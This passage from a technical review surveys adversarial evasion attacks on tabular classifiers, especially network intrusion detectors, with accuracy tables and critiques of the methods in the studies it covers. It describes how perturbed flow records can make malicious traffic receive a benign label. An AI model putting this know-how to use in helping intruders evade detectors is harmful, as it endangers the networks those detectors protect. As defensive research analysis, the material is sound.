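The gradient attack, CAPGD, converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. For the debt rule, the penalty could be |T − M − C|, which is 5,000 after the FGSM step. The attack then maximises

L(x, y) − Σ penaltyᵢ(x),

where L is the classifier's loss. A large enough rise in L can outweigh a small penalty, so the attack may settle on an invalid record. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, counts a rule as satisfied only when its penalty is exactly zero.

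The older CPGD uses the same penalties but rarely succeeds. CAPGD adds a repair after every step. If a rule defines one column in terms of others, the repair recalculates that column, as with total debt in the loan example. CAPGD also uses APGD's adaptive step size, adds momentum, and starts both from the original record and from a random one. A final check rejects any record that breaks a rule or exceeds the ℓ2 distance budget of 0.5.

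#### What the search adds

MOEVA, the search stage, runs for 100 generations. In each one, it combines and mutates a population of altered records and keeps those that do best on misclassification, distance and validity. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can cross regions where the penalties give PGD no useful direction.

Simonetto and colleagues tested five network designs on Lending Club loan data with ten relations and 19 fixed features. The designs were the transformers TabTransformer and TabNet; RLN, which regularises each weight separately; STG, which learns to switch off unhelpful features; and VIME, which first trains on unlabelled records. They attacked only loans that borrowers had failed to repay. The table gives the accuracy on these loans, counting invalid results as failed attacks.

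| Network | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

CPGD failed completely, so testing with it alone would have made all five networks look robust. Repair at each step of CAPGD lowered TabNet's accuracy on this dataset from 30.4% to 6.3%. It made almost no difference on the phishing and medical data, where the relations are mostly inequalities or if-then rules that leave no column to recalculate.

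Running the gradient attack first also saves time. Against RLN, CAPGD took one second and MOEVA took 50 seconds. CAA took 10 seconds because CAPGD left few loans for the MOEVA search.

On botnet traffic with 360 relations, CAPGD had no effect on any network, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy under the standard search, but its accuracy fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 generations. VIME's also fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG remained robust.

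#### Network design and adversarial training

The next table covers all four datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy under CAA after ordinary training, followed by the accuracy after adversarial training on PGD examples.

| Network | Phishing addresses | Loans | Botnet traffic | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9%; 56.7% | 7.9%; 70.3% | 95.3%; 95.3% | 45.9%; 65.1% |
| RLN | 10.8%; 56.2% | 0.0%; 63.0% | 94.0%; 97.1% | 60.9%; 66.6% |
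| VIME | 49.5%; 69.8% | 2.4%; 10.4% | 40.8%; 94.0% | 50.3%; 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0%; 90.0% | 53.6%; 12.1% | 95.3%; 95.1% | 63.8%; 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0%; 91.8% | 0.4%; 0.0% | 0.0%; 0.2% | 5.3%; 58.4% |

STG was the most robust network after ordinary training on three datasets and tied with TabTransformer on the fourth, possibly because changing a feature that the network has switched off has no effect. Adversarial training helped TabTransformer and RLN most on the phishing and loan data, but it damaged other networks. STG's clean accuracy on the unpaid loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and TabNet's fell to zero, leaving few or no correctly classified records to attack.

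These accuracies each cover only one class, such as phishing addresses or unpaid loans, so a model that labelled every address as phishing would score 100%. TabNet's 91.8% after adversarial training may partly reflect a bias towards the phishing label, since its clean accuracy on phishing addresses also rose, from 93.4% to 99.5%.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used CAA as the standard attack for a larger benchmark. It covers more than 200 models in five applications from finance, healthcare and security, and tests seven defences adapted from computer vision, with and without synthetic training data. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the benchmark removes altered records that violate the constraints.

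### Evasion of tabular foundation models

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested the foundation models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL alongside XGBoost. Each model had 2,000 labelled network traffic records to learn from or use as context. The attack changed only the record to be classified.

The attacker could see the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients, so the attacker trained a small neural network to imitate those probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the imitation, and tested the resulting records on the original model. The imitation agreed with the original on about 98–99% of clean records. Agreement on outputs does not guarantee similar gradients, so an attacker with full access might do better.

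The attack drew on CAPGD but left out its repair and penalties. It could change every feature and enforced only each feature's range, so many altered records may describe traffic that nobody could send. The table gives the largest difference between the attack's success rate and that of random noise with the same ℓ∞ budget. Budgets are in standard deviations, and the rates cover only records the model had classified correctly.

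| Model | CIC-IDS2017 traffic | N-BaIoT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 points at ε = 0.20 | 54.3 points at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 | 51.4 points at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 points at ε = 0.30 | 52.0 points at ε = 0.10 |

The attack's largest advantage over noise was similar for all three models, so the foundation models were not clearly easier or harder to evade than XGBoost. The budget at which this advantage peaked varied much more. For TabICL, the advantage fell to 0.6 points at ε = 0.50 on CIC-IDS2017, while on N-BaIoT it grew from 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 to its maximum at ε = 0.50.

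## Network-traffic classifiers under gradient and saliency attacks

A network intrusion detector labels traffic as benign or as a type of attack, and an intruder wants malicious traffic to get the benign label. Researchers usually study evasion by changing the numbers in a stored traffic record and checking the classifier's new label, without sending anything over a network. Most of these studies, including the one on tabular foundation models, keep each change small but do not check whether the altered numbers are consistent with each other.

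### Flow records and datasets

Most of these classifiers take flow records as input, not the content of the traffic. Each record summarises the packets that two machines exchanged during one connection. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) uses four datasets, of which NF-ToN-IoT has the fewest features. Its ten features are two port numbers, two protocol codes, the number of bytes and packets sent in each direction, the duration, and the TCP flags, which mark events such as the opening of a connection. Other datasets add statistics calculated from the same packets, such as bytes per second, the mean packet length and the average gap between packets.

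| Dataset | Content | Features |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Connections from an older benchmark, the 1999 KDD Cup data | 41 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Normal traffic and nine categories of attack | 42, 43 or 190 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Benign traffic and six types of attack | 77 |
| ACI-IoT-2023 | 1.23 million flows from internet-connected devices, with 11 types of attack | 30 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 1.16 million flows from internet-connected devices | 10 |
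| HIKARI-2021 | 555,278 flows of encrypted web traffic | 83 |

The number of features varies between researchers as well as between datasets. For UNSW-NB15, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, used 42 features, and Rajhans and Khawarev used 43. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, used 190, probably because they gave each protocol and service its own column. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.94 with 42 features and 4.14 with 190.

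All the 2026 studies below standardise their features, so ε is measured in standard deviations. Class balance also affects the results. In HIKARI-2021, 93% of flows are benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 93% accurate. Rajhans and Khawarev avoided this by sampling equal numbers of benign and malicious flows.

### Early saliency attacks

In her 2017 master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, Rigaki lowered the detection accuracy of several classifiers by 5% to 28% while changing 6.25% of each sample. She assumed a black-box setting, in which the attacker knew nothing about the classifier. Wang's *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* tested the leading attacks of the time against neural networks on NSL-KDD.

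Small or sparse changes can still produce a record that violates network protocols. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues adapted JSMA to follow protocol rules. They chose JSMA because an intruder may control only some features, so the number of changes matters more than how visible they are. Round-trip times, for example, depend partly on the network.

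One of Adaptive JSMA's two changes to the original JSMA lets the attack raise some features and lower others in the same run, so it can turn one protocol off and another on.

The second change restricts the search to features that fit the record's protocol. The researchers mark the transport protocols as primary features and use the training data to find which other features occur with each. If no UDP flow in the data has a TCP flag, the attack cannot set a TCP flag in a UDP record. When the attack selects a protocol, it also removes from the rest of the search every feature that never occurs with that protocol.

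Adaptive JSMA caused misclassification more than 95% of the time on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as often as on images. When Sheatsley and colleagues let it change only five randomly chosen features (12% of an NSL-KDD record), it still succeeded about half the time. Other types of model trained on similar data also misclassified up to 93% of the altered records. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do not appear to make a classifier robust.

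That conclusion depends on the form of the rules. Each one has the form "if the protocol is TCP, then feature 1 is in this set, feature 2 is in that set", and so on. A rule can require a port number between 1 and 65,535, but it cannot relate two numerical features. An altered record could therefore satisfy every rule and still list more bytes than its packets could carry.

A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) used a more general method to learn logical rules from intrusion and phishing data. It introduced the Constrained Saliency Projection, which combines two existing attacks and uses DPLL, a standard search procedure for logical formulas, to return records to the allowed set. The attack's low success rates on phishing data suggested that constraints add robustness, but Ben-Tov and colleagues' CaFA later did much better under the same kind of rules.

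### FGSM and PGD by type of traffic

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked three models trained on ACI-IoT-2023. The first was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences but here received each flow as a single step. The second was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Raj and colleagues call the third a convolutional network (CNN), but it consists of six fully connected layers.

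PGD took 40 steps of ε/4, which add up to ten times the perturbation budget. The forest has no gradient for FGSM or PGD to use, so Raj and colleagues tested it on the examples they had made for the CNN. The table gives accuracy over 246,283 test flows.

| Attack | ε | CNN | LSTM | Random forest (CNN's examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
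| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.10 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

With enough steps, PGD was stronger than FGSM against both neural networks at every budget. The CNN resisted the attacks better than the LSTM at ε = 0.01, but the LSTM was slightly more accurate at the larger budgets. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN for general use, but these results support this only for very small perturbations.

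The effect varied greatly between types of traffic. Raj and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flows assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of flows in a class that the model labels correctly). Under FGSM at ε = 0.10, the two neural networks' F1 scores for benign traffic fell from nearly 1 to about 0.2. Scores for password-guessing attacks barely changed, while those for scans and denial-of-service floods fell by amounts in between.

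These overall accuracy figures do not measure an intruder's success rate, which would be the share of malicious flows labelled benign. The attacks were untargeted and altered benign flows too, so a false alarm counts as a successful attack. The classifier has 12 classes, so mistaking one kind of scan for another also counts, although the detector would still raise an alarm. Port scans make up 36% of the test flows and strongly affect the totals, while the test set has only 142 UDP floods and one ARP spoofing flow.

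The paper explains the differences between classes partly with a CLEVER score. That name normally refers to an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes a label, but Raj and colleagues calculated the average distance between pairs of flows in the same class. A class can be widely spread and still lie close to a decision boundary, so the low scores for scans are weak evidence about why scans were vulnerable.

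### Why PGD was weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev found the opposite order on a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, where iterative PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM on both datasets. Their measure of robustness, mean accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, was 69.2% under FGSM and 73.3% under PGD on UNSW-NB15, and 61.0% and 72.5% on phishing data.

PGD's settings explain this. It took ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by only 0.10 if the attack starts at the original record. PGD then cannot use the full budget of 0.30, while FGSM moves every feature by the full amount in one step. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the UNSW-NB15 test with five step sizes and nine nonzero budgets from 0.033 to 0.30, always taking ten steps.

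| Attack | Distance the steps can cover | Budgets fully covered | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 77.6% |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 76.1% |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 72.4% |
| FGSM | the whole budget | 9 of 9 | 71.3% |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 67.9% |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 67.4% |

PGD became stronger than FGSM once its steps could cover every budget. With steps of 0.005, it did almost nothing, since the network's reported accuracy without an attack was 77.4%. (The figures for FGSM and for steps of 0.01 differ from the first comparison, which the paper attributes to different test samples.)

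Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, so they fall short at the larger budgets, the largest of which is 0.30. At a budget of 0.033, four steps are enough to reach the limit, and the projection only keeps the feature there. Rajhans and Khawarev argue instead that small steps fail at small budgets because the projection cuts them short, and they mistakenly add the ten steps up to 0.30. The shortfall is not specific to standardised tables, because the same condition on the steps applies to images.

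One recommendation is to set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. A feature can then reach the limit of ε only if its gradient never changes sign, so a larger step would be safer. Raj and colleagues take 40 steps of ε/4, which lets a feature reach the limit even if its gradient changes sign several times.

#### The same settings in a test of defences

Nasir and colleagues also used ten steps of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.30 on UNSW-NB15. They tested an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and their own method, LARAR, which adds penalties for layers that react strongly to attacks.

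| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% |

On the ordinary network, the attack success rates were 87.5% for FGSM and 91.1% for PGD. These rates are one minus the accuracy, so they include the 5.8% of flows that the network misclassified without an attack.

PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM on both trained networks. It started from a random point within the budget, which changes the distances a little. A feature whose gradient keeps its sign can reach the more harmful limit only if it starts in the sixth of the range closest to that limit. On average, such a feature ends about 0.09 from its original value in the harmful direction, compared with 0.30 under FGSM. PGD's success on the ordinary network suggests that most flows there needed a much smaller change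 than the budget allowed.

Nasir and colleagues also trained LARAR on PGD examples with the same small steps, so the network may have learned to resist this weak version in particular. An attack with longer steps would probably lower the 33.2%. The cause of LARAR's gain of about four points is also uncertain, because the weights on its two layer penalties ended near −19, and a negative weight rewards the sensitivity that the method is meant to reduce.

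The two studies' results are hard to reconcile if they are taken to measure FGSM alone. Both used the same file of 82,332 UNSW-NB15 records, standardised the features and attacked a network with two hidden layers. Nasir and colleagues' ordinary network had 12.5% accuracy at ε = 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarev's network averaged 69.2% over all budgets up to 0.30, so its accuracy could have fallen that low only near the top of the range. But their network was smaller and much less accurate before the attack, at 77.4% against 94.2%. As with JSMA on handwritten digits, the published success rate depends heavily on which trained network is attacked.

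### Equal ε under two norms

Olukola and Rahimi used ε = 0.02 for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on the 77 features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They report a success rate of only 16.6% for ℓ2 PGD and attribute it to the small budget in a space with so many features.

A change of 0.02 in all 77 features has an ℓ2 length of

0.02 × √77 ≈ 0.175,

which is almost nine times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attack that spreads its budget evenly can move each feature by only 0.02/√77 ≈ 0.0023 standard deviations.

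How much stronger an ℓ∞ attack is than an ℓ2 attack at the same ε depends on the classifier's weights. For a linear score with weights w and ε = 0.02, the best ℓ∞ attack changes the score by 0.02‖w‖₁ and the best ℓ2 attack by 0.02‖w‖₂. If all 77 weights have the same magnitude, the ℓ∞ attack has √77 ≈ 8.8 times the effect, which equals the ratio of the perturbations' ℓ2 lengths. If only ten features matter equally and the rest don't matter, it has √10 ≈ 3.2 times the effect. If the classifier uses one feature, the two attacks are equally strong. The ℓ2 attack is never stronger at the same ε, because every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.02 also lies within the ℓ∞ budget.

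The paper's accuracy figures contradict this order. They come from an ensemble of six models that classifies each flow by majority vote. In one test, the ensemble's accuracy was 83.4% under ℓ2 PGD, which matches the success rate of 16.6%, but 95.1% under FGSM and 95.5% under ℓ∞ PGD. By the same measure, the two ℓ∞ attacks succeeded 4.9% and 4.5% of the time, so ℓ2 PGD, supposedly the weak attack, was the most successful of the three.

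Olukola and Rahimi state that they aimed for a success rate above 50% before including an attack. They may have measured success on the model used to make the examples but accuracy on the ensemble, and examples made for one model may not transfer to the ensemble. Whatever the cause, the 16.6% figure cannot be used to measure how much weaker an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 is, though the calculation of lengths is sound without it.

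Olukola and Rahimi attribute their ensemble's lower average accuracy under attack on UNSW-NB15 (52.9%, compared with 80.7% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018) to that dataset's larger number of features. They argue that with 190 features instead of 77, the same ε is √(190/77) ≈ 1.57 times as strong. This holds for the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ perturbation, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 gives the same length in both datasets. Their own check also counts against the explanation, because the ensemble's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 was still only 51.5% when they halved ε to 0.01, which more than cancels the factor of 1.57.

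### Neural detectors and tree ensembles

Many security systems use random forests or boosted trees such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Suppose a tree labels a flow malicious if its duration exceeds 1 second. Raising the duration from 0.90 to 0.95 seconds doesn't change the label, but raising it from 0.98 to 1.01 seconds changes the label to malicious. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation.

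Researchers therefore often make examples on a neural network and test them on the trees, as Raj and colleagues did. This is a transfer attack, not a white-box attack, because it doesn't use the forest's thresholds. An attacker who could read those thresholds might find smaller perturbations or get more flows misclassified, so the forest may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it even if the transferred examples fail. Each transferred example that succeeds proves that the forest misclassifies that input, but the success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker with full access could achieve.

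#### The random forest's collapse

Raj and colleagues' forest lost 73 points of accuracy at ε = 0.01, even though this was the weaker kind of test. Its accuracy hardly changed further at larger values of ε. They attribute this to the abrupt thresholds of decision trees.

The examples reduced the forest's accuracy far more than that of the CNN used to generate them. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the CNN was 95.5% accurate and the forest 26.8%. If the perturbations had exploited a weakness that both models shared, the CNN's accuracy should have fallen sharply too. The forest probably reacted to almost any small change in all 30 features.

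The forest's remaining accuracy is close to the benign share of the test flows, 26.9% (66,299 of 246,283). A model that labelled every flow benign would have that accuracy and an average F1 score, weighted by class size, of 0.114, and the forest scored 0.116 under FGSM at ε = 0.01. This suggests that the forest labelled nearly every flow benign, the outcome an intruder would want. However, Raj and colleagues write that its classification of benign traffic failed almost completely, which does not fit this reading.

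The choice of features may have contributed. The 30 features include the time of each flow and an encoded flow identifier. If the people who recorded the data ran each attack at a set time, a forest could recognise attacks by their timestamps. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a step of 0.01 would shift them by about 14 minutes, possibly outside the attack period. The study did not test this explanation. Retraining the forest without these two features would test it.

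Olukola and Rahimi's results also suggest that tree ensembles can be sensitive to changes that are not guided by a gradient. Four of their six models are decision trees or ensembles of trees. The full ensemble had 95.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02, but 49.1% when they raised every feature by 0.05 standard deviations and 54.5% under Gaussian noise of the same scale. Raising every feature reduced accuracy the most and requires no knowledge of the models, but the comparison is not exact because both changes are larger than the FGSM step.

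Transferred examples can still carry useful information about a tree ensemble. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, examples made on a network that imitated XGBoost were, at some budgets, far more effective than random noise of the same size. The results for Raj and colleagues' forest lack this comparison with noise.

#### Attacks that query the trees

Rajhans and Khawarev attacked random forests and XGBoost directly by querying them. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature slightly and observing the output. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label to search for the decision boundary. Square Attack is the random search from AutoAttack. The table gives mean accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30.

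| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 61.9% | 49.2% |
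| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

An evaluation with ZOO alone would make XGBoost look almost perfectly robust on two of the three datasets. ZOO's small test changes usually do not cross any of the trees' split thresholds, so the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. This resembles gradient masking in neural networks, although it is not a deliberate defense. On phishing data, increasing the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's accuracy. ZOO obtained nonzero gradient estimates more often on random forests because averaging many trees makes the output change in smaller, more frequent jumps.

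Square Attack was the strongest in every row with only 150 queries per record. Small differences between attacks are unreliable because the attacks had different numbers of queries, and HopSkipJump ran on 120 records while the others ran on 300. On XGBoost, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack was large, averaging between 53 and 58 points over five random seeds on each dataset, including the phishing data.

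Neither neural networks nor tree models were consistently more robust, and the two families were tested with different attacks. On UNSW-NB15, the small neural network kept a mean accuracy of at least 67% under every version of FGSM and PGD, while Square Attack reduced the forest to 18.4%. But the network started 19 points below the forest, and Rajhans and Khawarev did not run Square Attack on it. On the phishing data, the network's 61.0% accuracy under FGSM fell between the forest's 79.3% and XGBoost's 36.2% under Square Attack.

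Training on altered records helped some tree models. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set. XGBoost's mean accuracy under that attack rose from 37.2% to 75.5% on the phishing data, and the forest's rose from 18.4% to 34.0% on UNSW-NB15. But the forest's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.0% on the phishing data, where it was already fairly robust.

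### Altered records that match no real flow

Many features in a flow record can be calculated from others. The mean packet length is the number of bytes divided by the number of packets, and the data rate is the number of bytes divided by the duration. FGSM perturbs each feature separately. The table shows an invented flow before and after a step of ε = 0.1, with gradient signs chosen for the example.

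| Feature | Original | Standard deviation | After the step | Value implied by the new counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 40 | 6 | – |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 50,000 | 11,000 | – |
| Duration | 2 s | 10 s | 3 s | – |
| Mean packet length | 600 bytes | 300 bytes | 570 bytes | 1,833 bytes |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,667 |

Every feature stays within the budget, but the record is now inconsistent in two ways. Six packets with a mean length of 570 bytes cannot carry 11,000 bytes, and 11,000 bytes in 3 seconds is not 1,000 bytes per second. Recalculating the mean packet length would move it 4.1 standard deviations from its original value, 41 times the budget. The new mean would also exceed the 1,500 bytes that a standard Ethernet packet can carry, so the counts would have to change again. After these corrections, the classifier might return to its original label.

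Protocol codes cause a similar problem. Raj and colleagues encoded TCP, UDP and ICMP as integers and then standardised them. A small step moves the code to a fraction that matches no protocol.

The example shows that limiting the change in each feature does not ensure that the ratios between features stay valid. This undermines the claim by Nasir and colleagues that their ℓ∞ limit keeps the traffic valid because no feature moves by more than ε. Raj and colleagues describe the changes at ε ≤ 0.1 as modest enough to be plausible, but acknowledge that FGSM and PGD produce "broken network packet samples". Rajhans and Khawarev note that a flow's ratio of bytes to packets has physical limits, and that none of their five attacks enforces those limits.

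Requiring attacks to produce valid records can make them much less successful. On botnet traffic, this requirement completely stopped Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, although their slower search still succeeded against some of the networks.

The reported rates for flow records therefore do not reliably bound what an intruder could do. They can be too high because they count records that no real flow could produce, false alarms, and confusion between types of attack. They can also be too low where PGD's steps could not reach the perturbation limit or where the adversarial examples were generated on a different model. Raj and colleagues' 28.7% accuracy for the CNN under PGD, for example, measures its response to changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation in the stored feature values. Estimating evasion risk would require counting only the altered malicious records that still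 describe possible traffic and that the network labels benign.
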